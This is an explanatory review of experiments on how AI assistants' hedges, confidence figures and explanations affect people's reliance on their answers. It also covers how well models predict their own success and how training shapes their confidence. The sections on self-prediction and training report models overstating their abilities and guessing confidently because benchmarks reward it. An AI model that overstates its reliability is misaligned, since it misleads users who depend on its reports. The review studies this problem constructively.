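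People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the search engine's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal hedge had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues mainly compared each hedge with no hedge, so these results aren't enough to show that "I'm not sure" works better than "there is uncertainty".

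The hedges in this experiment appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. If people had just rejected the hedged answers, they would have thrown out about as many right answers as wrong ones. So the improvement probably came from checking answers, which people were free to do. With an assistant that is wrong on one question in 20, the same hedges would lead people to check many more right answers for every error they caught.

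The exact wording matters a great deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people who saw a model's answer to a trivia question chose whether to use it or look the answer up themselves. These are some of the phrases that introduced the answers:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
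| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between 4% and 96% is not. People treated "I'm not sure" almost as an instruction to look the answer up. If an assistant says it about an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, nearly everyone will set that answer aside. This does little harm when checking takes a few seconds, but it could do more to a patient who can't reach a pharmacist at midnight.

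Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can tell how uncertain a model is. They had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Readers couldn't see these probabilities.

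Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 to 0.60 on the AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of that information reached readers. Readers of the exam answers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimate, since the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, but it wouldn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

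Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their actual confidence. Readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this selection, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no reader used an assistant whose hedges were consistently honest, and people who did might learn to take the hedges seriously or might stop noticing them.

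Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared hedges in the right places with hedges an assistant could realistically produce. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 finds and places it. The AI had picked the wrong piece in about 64% of the moves. The 210 participants read the exchanges and decided whether to accept each move.

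| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| Message plus exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
| Description plus hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 |

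With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. When the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, people did about as well as those who could see the board. No real assistant could place hedges this way, because it would need to know which of its moves were wrong.

Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty didn't improve sorting. They were placed little better than at random, since 69% of the moves that got one were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. People accepted 49% of right moves that came with these hedges, compared with 87% of the same moves without a hedge. The overall gap was 10 points, compared with 22 with the description alone, though this difference could be due to chance.

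These near-random hedges didn't help, although Kim and colleagues' uninformative ones did. The most likely reason is that Kim's participants could look up the answer before deciding, while Poelitz's could only judge what they were shown. A hedge that doesn't track the AI's accuracy can still be useful if it leads to a good check. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer one might place its hedges better.

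### Explanations

In the puzzle game, an exact description of the piece the AI had placed helped people a good deal in telling correct placements from mistakes, even though it expressed no doubt. If someone asked for a pink spiral and the AI said it had placed a blue one, the mistake was obvious. The original message often just repeated the person's own words, so there was nothing to compare with the request.

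Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations as well as the hedges. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third kind of response gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Across the three models, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers' discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference.

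Most of these readers didn't know the subject. When they rejected the model's answer to an exam question and chose another, their choice was right 33% of the time and the model's answer 39%. A longer explanation mostly gave them more text that sounded knowledgeable. The patient with warfarin is in the same position if an assistant gives her two paragraphs on liver enzymes.

The 27 students in Cohen and colleagues' study also became more confident, but not more accurate, when they saw an explanation in addition to the AI's answer to a visual puzzle. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw the explanation.

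This makes the success of explanations on the LSAT questions seem surprising, but they may have helped there because readers could check them more easily. An LSAT question gives all the facts, so a careful reader can compare each step of an argument with the text and notice mistakes. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to follow, and an explanation of a medical fact often relies on other facts that the reader doesn't know. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it directly, and the experiments also differed in other ways, including the models and the students.

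Blanchard and colleagues come to a similar view in their review. Explanations alone can make people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. The review also describes a study in which people became better at catching errors in three areas after reading where the AI tended to fail. An AI could give a family doctor this kind of warning by saying, "I often miss interactions that depend on kidney function."

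### Making people answer first

Designers can also change when people see the AI's message without changing the message itself. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept the AI's advice, for example by having them answer before they see its recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did.

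People tended to trust and like a system less the better they did with it. A company that picks designs by user ratings could therefore drop the ones that work best. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Others may find the extra step tiresome and switch to an assistant that doesn't require it.

Answering a question before seeing the AI's advice doesn't by itself stop people from following wrong advice. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and those who saw plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions. On these questions, participants also gained more confidence, on average, when they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they had judged it correctly. Someone's confidence after taking an assistant's advice is therefore a poor test of whether she was right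 to take it.

### Which messages improve sorting

General disclaimers and overall accuracy figures mostly change how much people trust the AI overall. Because they are the same for every answer, they can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to check, and there is little evidence that they do this. An overall figure can be worth giving to someone whose trust is far too high or too low, such as a patient who doesn't take any chatbot seriously.

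Confidence figures and hedges can help people sort right answers from wrong ones when they differ between the two. Explanations can also help when the reader can check them. The most promising messages tested here point to something specific: the piece the AI chose, a step in an argument, or the kind of case where the AI tends to fail.

Even an informative hedge can do harm if people respond by falling back on their own guess. Suppose a patient's guess contradicts the assistant on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on 90 of them. It hedges 20 answers, of which five are wrong. These hedges are informative, since 25% of the hedged answers are wrong and only about 6% of the others. If a hedge makes her 40 points less likely to follow an answer, then on average she avoids two errors but loses six right answers. If she instead calls a pharmacist who gets all 20 right, she avoids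 all five errors and loses no right answers, though she has to spend time on 20 calls. A hedge is therefore much safer when the assistant also says whom to ask and what to ask them.

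## Experiments on telling people how they compare with the AI

A patient who hears that an assistant is 85% sure of its answer still has to judge how likely her own guess is to be right before she can decide which to follow. In most experiments on AI advice, participants receive information only about the AI and have to judge themselves without help. In a few, researchers have measured how well people judge themselves or tried to help them do it.

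### How people misjudge themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people two sets of six logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI's advice, and answered again. The advice was right on four questions in each set. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

| Estimate after the first set | Final answers right | Errors corrected after right advice (RAIR) | Right answers kept after wrong advice (RSR) |
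|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 27% | 27% |

The 101 people who overestimated their scores rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their errors. He and colleagues conclude that an inflated view of one's own ability leads to under-reliance. That is plausible, but these figures can't establish it, because the grouping depends partly on the scores. If everyone guessed four out of six, someone who rejected good advice and got two right would count as overestimating, and someone who followed it and got five right would count as underestimating, although both rated themselves the same. The people who overestimated also gave up more of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which seems inconsistent with being too confident to take advice.

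Between the two sets, half the participants took a short tutorial that showed them the right answers to four practice questions and explained their mistakes. Among those whose first estimate had been wrong, the average error in the estimate fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. People who had overestimated then used the advice somewhat better, though the improvement didn't pass the researchers' threshold for significance. People who had underestimated dropped from 73% to 55% right.

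He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made the second group think they were better than the AI, or put them off the AI by showing its mistakes. Regression to the mean could also explain the results. People who underestimate their score have often just done unusually well, and people who overestimate it unusually badly, so both groups would probably move back towards the average without any tutorial. The researchers compared each group with its own earlier results, which can't rule this out. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that telling people who underestimate themselves the truth about their ability harms them.

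Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked people to estimate their scores on 20 LSAT questions. In the second of two studies, they promised 452 participants a bonus for accurate estimates. Those who used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) got 13.3 questions right on average but estimated 17.1. Those without AI got 9.7 right on average and estimated 13.6.

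In the second study, ChatGPT improved people's answers, but the groups with and without it both overestimated their scores by almost four questions. The headline of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes too far. The first study had seemed to show that AI made overestimation worse, but it compared ChatGPT users with people from an earlier experiment by other researchers. The second study is better evidence because it had its own control group.

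In the first study, the researchers also asked 246 participants how well they would have done without ChatGPT and how well ChatGPT would have done without them.

| Questions right out of 20 | Participants' average estimate afterwards | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participant without AI | 11.6 | about 9.5 (earlier experiment) |
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |

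(The 17.7 is a little too high, because the spread of the answers implies that a few people entered numbers above 20.)

On average, participants correctly believed that ChatGPT was better than they were at these questions, but they overestimated their own ability and rated ChatGPT's even higher. An assistant that told them "I'm better than you at these questions" would have repeated what they already believed. It would have helped them more to hear that it got about a third of the questions wrong. Participants also had trouble telling which of their own answers were wrong, as their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Those who knew more about the technical side of AI tended to make slightly worse estimates.

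In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants in every group underestimated their scores on a six-question final test, by between half a question and one question on average. An assistant therefore can't assume that its user is overconfident.

### How the two findings fit together

Participants in the study by He and colleagues seemed to trust themselves too much to take advice, while those in Fernandes and colleagues' studies took plenty of advice and then overrated the result. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) tries to explain both with what he calls metacognitive decoupling. The quality of people's work is a fair guide to how much they understand when they work without AI, but with AI a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's. If she judges her ability by that work, her opinion of herself rises faster than her understanding.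 She then can't rely on her self-assessment to decide when to take advice, so she may take too much or too little. For example, a family doctor who credits herself with the assistant's good answers might later overrule it.

Koch synthesizes other people's research and presents no new data, and neither experiment followed anyone from the first error to the second. One of Fernandes and colleagues' results also counts against the idea, at least over a short period. Participants' average estimate of their own unaided score was 11.6 both before and after they used ChatGPT, so about 40 minutes of help didn't raise their opinion of their own ability, though months of use might.

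A simpler explanation may be enough. In both experiments, people estimated how many of their *final* answers were right, and many were too confident in those answers. In one experiment, they had often refused to change their answer, and in the other, they had often copied it from ChatGPT.

### A system that compares the user with the AI

If people are poor judges of their own accuracy, a system could estimate it for them. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built one that makes a separate estimate for each case. The task was to predict from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

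Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. The system turned her answers into a set of if-then rules, and she changed any that didn't match how she thought. For each new case, the system found ten similar cases with known outcomes, applied her rules to them, and checked how often the rules were right:

$$\text{chance she is right} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big[w_i c_i + 0.5(1-w_i)\big], \qquad w_i = \frac{2}{2+d_i}$$

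Here *c* is 1 if her rules give the right answer for the similar case and 0 if they don't, and *d* is the distance between that case and the new one. A very distant case contributes 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Suppose all ten cases have a distance of 0.5, so each has a weight of 0.8, and her rules get seven of them right. The estimate is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66%. If the AI is 60% sure of its own answer, the system rates her as the better judge of this case.

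In a test with 30 people, Ma and colleagues looked at the cases that either the person or the AI got right, but not both. The system picked the one who was right in 76% of these cases. A simpler rule, which picks the AI whenever the AI's confidence is above 70%, did so in 67%.

The main experiment had 289 participants. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's advice and its confidence. The other three groups got advice in ways that depended on the comparison:

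- *Displayed comparison*: two gauges showed the participant's and the AI's chances of being right, under a sentence saying which of them "might have a higher probability of making a correct decision".
- *Changed order*: when the system rated the participant higher, she had to answer before she saw the advice. Otherwise the advice came first.
- *Withheld advice*: when the system rated the participant higher, she saw the AI's explanation but not its answer.

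| | Final answers right |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% |
| Participants without AI | 72.1% |
| Advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Displayed comparison | 75.8% |
| Changed order | 76.7% |
| Withheld advice | 75.4% |

All three groups that benefited from the comparison did better than either people or the AI alone, which is complementarity. Only the changed order was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.03), though the other two fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). People followed wrong advice less often, with no detectable drop in how often they followed right advice. This is a better result than most of the disclaimers and hedges produced, but the gain of four percentage points is small, at less than one extra right answer per person over 20 cases.

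In their comments, 32% of the people who saw the display said they followed whoever had the higher figure, themselves or the AI, 25% said they ignored the figures, and 23% doubted that the system could know how good they were. That doubt was reasonable, because in the earlier test the estimates correlated only moderately with people's real accuracy (0.48, where 1 is perfect), even after each person had judged 20 cases and corrected her own rules. Users have much more reason to doubt a chat assistant that guesses their ability from a few messages.

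A few people (8%) lost confidence when the system gave them a low figure. That is the right reaction if the figure is accurate, but an inaccurate one could lead a pharmacologist to abandon a correct view. Ma and colleagues designed the two other versions partly for this reason, since neither has to state a figure. But users can dispute a stated comparison much more easily than the order in which a screen shows things. In a later paper, Ma and colleagues worried that such designs might compromise people's autonomy. The displayed comparison scored only one point lower than the changed order, so respecting user agency may reduce accuracy very little here.

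### Training people to judge themselves

The later paper, *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), tried instead to improve people's own estimates. It first compared three methods on 241 people who predicted incomes without AI. Some had to give reasons why their answer might be wrong, some bet on their answers, and some did 20 practice cases with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Giving reasons and practising with feedback both improved calibration, while betting had no clear effect. Giving reasons was hard work, and participants found it more complicated. People with no training were worse calibrated than people who used either of the effective methods, but they were more likely to think their confidence was about right.

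Another 117 people made predictions with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. About half of them did the practice with feedback first. Those who practiced were less likely than the others to give a wrong final answer when the AI's advice was right, but about as likely to do so when it was wrong. Only the group that practiced had a higher final accuracy than the AI.

Better self-knowledge may not have been the reason. The trained participants were right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, and their final answers were not significantly better than that. They had seen the outcomes of 20 practice cases, while the others had seen only a few demonstrations, so they may simply have learned to predict incomes. A fairer test would show both groups the outcomes and give only one group feedback on confidence.

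The training did make people more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. That is sensible if both are well calibrated, but when the AI was confident and wrong, or hesitant and right, the trained group made more errors than the untrained one. People who learn to compare their confidence with an assistant's are more exposed to mistakes in the assistant's confidence, so developers should first check that the assistant is well calibrated.

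A user's confidence may also depend on the assistant's. Koch, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own judgments tracked the confidence the AI expressed, and that the effect lasted after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on results reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Suppose a family doctor is 60% sure of her plan, and after an hour with an assistant that always sounds certain, she feels 75% sure of plans like it. Her judgment is no better, but she now needs a stronger objection to change her mind. An assistant could ask how sure she is before stating its own confidence, though if the effect lasts, this would protect only her first few answers.

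In Biswas and colleagues' experiment with grammar, travel and image questions, participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy were a better predictor of whether they accepted its output than their self-confidence was. (According to the abstract, self-confidence still reduced reliance among people with the same beliefs about the AI, but according to the introduction it didn't.) Participants also changed their beliefs about the AI only about half as much as the evidence warranted. If these results apply to chat assistants, describing the assistant's ability will affect behaviour more than describing the user's, and one mention may not be enough to correct users' beliefs.

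### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of many experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. According to Fernandes and colleagues' summary, adding an AI improves performance when people are better than the AI alone, but the teams do worse as the AI gets stronger. "Worse" here probably means worse than the better of the two working alone, since a strong AI can help people a great deal even when the team does worse than the AI would by itself.

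Take a person who, in disagreements, accepts half of the AI's right corrections and a tenth of its wrong ones. If errors are independent, here is how she does on 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Alone | AI alone | Errors she fixes | Right answers she gives up | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is the stronger | 90 | 70 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| The AI is the stronger | 70 | 90 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 82.8 |

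She treats advice the same way in both rows. In the first, the AI helps her by less than a point, and the team does better than either she or the AI does alone. In the second, it helps her by nearly 13 points, but the team is still seven points below the AI alone. Keeping one's own answer unless there is a good reason to change it works well for people who judge better than the AI, but badly for those who judge worse. Many people don't know which group they are in, so telling them truthfully how they compare could help most in the second row.

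The experiments described here fit this pattern. In Ma and colleagues' 2023 study, people were slightly better than the AI, and three of the four kinds of advice produced complementarity. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people alone got 49% of the questions right, ChatGPT got 68%, and the two together got 67%. The researchers note that 59% of the ChatGPT users scored higher than ChatGPT's average. That isn't much evidence of teamwork, since someone who copied every answer from ChatGPT would also often beat its average by getting one of its better runs.

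A model newer than GPT-4o would probably get nearly all of these questions right, so users could do little better than copy its answers.

### Hearing that a machine is better

People's attitudes to machines also affect how they take a comparison. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg and colleagues, 2019) found that advice from an algorithm influenced people more than advice from a person. He and colleagues, who summarise both papers, call these attitudes contradictory. They could also be two stages of one reaction, in which people expect a lot from a machine and are then unusually disappointed when it fails.

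If so, an assistant that says "I'm better than you at this" may lose credibility when it makes its first obvious mistake. The claim raises expectations, and the mistake seems to refute it, even though an assistant can be better without being perfect. The assistant might lose less credibility by saying "I'm right about nine times in ten on questions like this, so I'll sometimes be wrong." That is only a guess, since neither study tested different ways for an algorithm to describe its own accuracy.

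Two related findings bear on how to make such a claim. Dietvorst and colleagues found in another study that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its advice. Logg and colleagues found that experts may discount an algorithm's advice more than lay people do. Discounting the advice doesn't harm a pharmacologist who is more accurate than the assistant, but a family doctor who isn't more accurate could make more mistakes as a result.

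Distrusting an AI after it makes an error can be rational. In He and colleagues' tutorial, the AI got two of the four practice questions wrong, compared with a third of the questions in the main sets. Anyone who judged the AI by the tutorial alone would have underestimated it. But participants' stated trust in the AI didn't change, so underestimating it probably isn't why some of them did worse afterwards.

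### Testing comparison claims in conversation

None of these experiments had a chat assistant tell users, in conversation, that it was better or worse at something than they were. Such experiments seem to be rare. Ma and colleagues came closest when they displayed a comparison, but it was a standard sentence shown to online participants who were guessing strangers' incomes. The participants had little at stake and couldn't ask the system why it rated them lower.

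A good experiment would start by testing the participants and the assistant on the same kind of question, so that the researchers know which comparisons are true. It would then randomly assign participants to hear no claim, the assistant's confidence alone, a true comparison, one that overstates the assistant's relative ability, or one that understates it. Some of the true comparisons should describe average ability and others the case at hand, since whoever is better on average may be worse in a particular case. Participants should include both professionals and lay people, because the same comparison can be true for a patient and false for a pharmacologist.

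All participants should answer before seeing the advice, so that the researchers can calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Participants should also be free to look things up and question the assistant, because telling them how they compare with it may help mainly by getting them to check its advice.

The experiment would need many participants if the assistant is usually right. Suppose it answers 90% of 20 questions correctly, and each person's own first answer is right on one of the two questions it gets wrong. The researchers would then have one chance per person to see whether she switches from a right answer to a wrong one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in how often people switch, they would need about 385 people in each group, or more than 1,900 for the five groups. Planting extra errors would reduce the number needed, but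 then a claim that the assistant is usually right might no longer be true.

These experiments should also test people again a few weeks later, without the assistant. Correctly telling someone that the assistant is better could improve her answers today but also persuade her to stop practising. If the claim is false, she could underrate her own judgment long after the experiment.

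## Whether models know what they can do, and how training changes it

Researchers can test an assistant before an experiment and give it a true comparison to pass on, but nobody supplies one in an ordinary chat. If the assistant can't predict when it will succeed, its claim that "I'm more likely to be right than you" is only a guess, even when it is true.

### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well models predict their own success on programming tasks. In the first of three experiments, each model read 1,140 short Python tasks and gave the probability that it would solve each one. The model attempted the tasks separately, and the researchers compared its average prediction with the share it solved.

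Every model overestimated its own ability, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In most research on AI confidence, a model rates an answer it has already written. A patient deciding whether to ask an assistant or ring a pharmacist needs a prediction beforehand, such as "I'm good at drug interactions." Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task there before making its prediction. This isolates prediction better but makes the test less like ordinary use.

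In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work, one after another. It earned a dollar for each task it accepted and solved, and lost a dollar for each one it accepted and failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half, which meant that accepting every offer earned nothing on average. Earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation so the model could learn from them.

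An overconfident model can fail to benefit from its ability to tell easier tasks from harder ones. Suppose a model gains $1 for each accepted task it solves and loses $1 for each one it fails. It can solve 60% of the tasks in the half it is more confident about and 40% of the rest. If it is so overconfident that it accepts every task, it breaks even. If it accepts only the first half, it earns an average of 20 cents per accepted task, even though its ranking of the tasks is the same.

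Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half the tasks, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it would succeed at. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned about nothing. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, even after repeated failures. Sonnet's stated chance of success fell much less than its willingness to accept work. It had become fairly careful in practice, but it would still have given too high a figure to a user who asked how likely it was to succeed.

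In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems, taking up to 70 steps on each, and predicted their success after every step. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the predictions to improve as the models learned more about each problem. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and slowly on problems they went on to fail, so by the later steps they were confident about both. Models with hidden reasoning switched on did no better than the others. If chat assistants behave similarly, a patient shouldn't take an assistant's growing certainty over a long conversation as a sign that it is getting closer to the right answer.

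An assistant can be overconfident and still judge its own abilities as well as its user judges hers. Barkan and colleagues had no human participants, but they cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models told their right and wrong answers apart about as well as people did, or better. People overestimate themselves too, as Fernandes and colleagues' LSAT participants did. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested are about a year old.

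### Effort and ability as better signals

Part of the problem may be what researchers ask models. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered questions from 38 tasks, including maths, coding, science and translation. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, ability and understanding from 1 to 10, along with three qualities closer to emotions, such as how pleasant the task was.

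Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. The best single rating for each model beat confidence by an average of seven to ten AUC points, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This slightly overstates the advantage, because it comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. The emotional ratings were of little use.

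Effort worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on tasks that mostly needed recall. A likely reason is that a model can produce a wrong fact as easily as a right one. For example, whether clarithromycin interacts with warfarin is mostly a matter of recall, so low effort would be weak evidence that the answer is right. Choosing between a different antibiotic and an extra blood test for a patient who takes six drugs and has poor kidney function takes more reasoning, so it could be useful for the model to warn that the answer was hard to work out.

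Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort ratings overestimated success less than confidence did. This result is weaker than the one on discrimination because an effort rating of 3 isn't a probability, so its calibration depends on how researchers convert it into one.

The researchers then let six models decline to answer hard questions, with or without first reflecting on one or more of these qualities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28.2% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all, and 32.2% of those it chose to answer when it could decline. Reflecting on confidence first raised this to 35.2%, on effort to 39.4%, and on confidence, effort and ability together to 41.5%. Gemini 3 Flash rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%. Its ratings were informative, but it made little use of them when deciding whether to decline. In contrast, Sonnet 3.5's decisions about job offers improved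 more than its stated predictions. A developer therefore has to test separately what a model reports about its ability and how it uses that information.

### Predicting its own behaviour

An assistant might also tell a doctor that it would give the same answer however she worded the question. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested such claims in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They ran a model several times on a prompt, often with and without a small change, and compared its behaviour with its answers to questions such as "Would this change your answer?"

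In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple maths problem. They predicted that inserting a short misleading statement would make no difference, but when the researchers inserted it, GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code would use certain standard functions, but the code used them in one run out of five.

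A raw score on such questions can mislead, because a model that changes its answer in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much each model beat a simple rule that always predicts the most common or average result. Current models did somewhat better than the rule but still had a lot of room for improvement, and the most capable models weren't always the best at predicting their own behavior.

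Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, improved these predictions in three families of models. But the improvement may not have come from special access to the model's own workings. After training, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could predict its own. The evidence is mixed, though, because another pair of models did show an advantage in predicting themselves.

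When an assistant compares its ability with a patient's, she needs its estimate of its own accuracy to be right, whether that estimate comes from self-knowledge or from a table of test results. If models have little special insight into themselves, giving an assistant its measured accuracy on drug interactions may work better than asking it to estimate that accuracy itself.

### Why training can spoil confidence

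Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then train it further to be useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage makes some errors unavoidable, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Its probabilities should still be fairly well calibrated.

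The second stage could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead, because developers choose and improve models using tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit.

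If two models answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly and with high confidence, each might still have a 20% chance of guessing each remaining answer. A model that leaves those 30 blank scores 70, while one that guesses scores 76 on average and ranks higher in league tables that count only correct answers, despite giving its users about 24 wrong ones.

People's preferences may add to the problem. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites earlier work that found worse calibration in models trained on human feedback and attributed this to raters marking down hedged answers.

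Kalai and colleagues propose changing the marks. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering pays only if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*), and the term *pt* cancels on both sides, leaving *p* > *t*. So the model should answer exactly when it is more confident than the threshold. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right:

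| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.00 | "I don't know" |

With the threshold at 75%, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, and the one that guesses scores 70 + 6 − 72, or 4. (These scores use a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, which follows from the paper's formula, although the paper gives it as 2.)

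Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests that developers already compete on, because an extra test for honesty would have little influence alongside dozens that reward guessing. They also want the threshold stated openly, so that one model can do well at every threshold. An assistant trained this way could apply a threshold of 95% for a patient who can't check its answer, and 60% for a pharmacologist who will spot most mistakes.

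Their argument shows that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, but not how much of today's overconfidence comes from that marking. The proposed rule also tests only whether the model is on the correct side of the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and the user can't tell the two apart.

### Rewarding an accurate number

To train a model to report the number itself, developers can use a reward based on squared error. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. They rewarded it with

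$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one loses *q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is a penalty for any gap between the stated confidence and the true probability, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, the model earns 0.49 on average by reporting 70%, 0.40 by reporting 100%, and 0.45 by reporting 50%. When it reports honestly, it earns *p*², which grows with *p*, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

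The reward needs its first *c* because, with the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues also show that not every scoring rule for confidence can replace the squared error. With a logarithmic rule, a right answer would score 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one ln(1 − *q*). An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would then score about −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would score zero. Even with honestly stated confidence, the model's best answer would score lower on average than the absurd one whenever it was less than about 65% likely to be right.

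Researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For many of the questions, they removed a paragraph the model needed, so that it would sometimes have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, maths and science.

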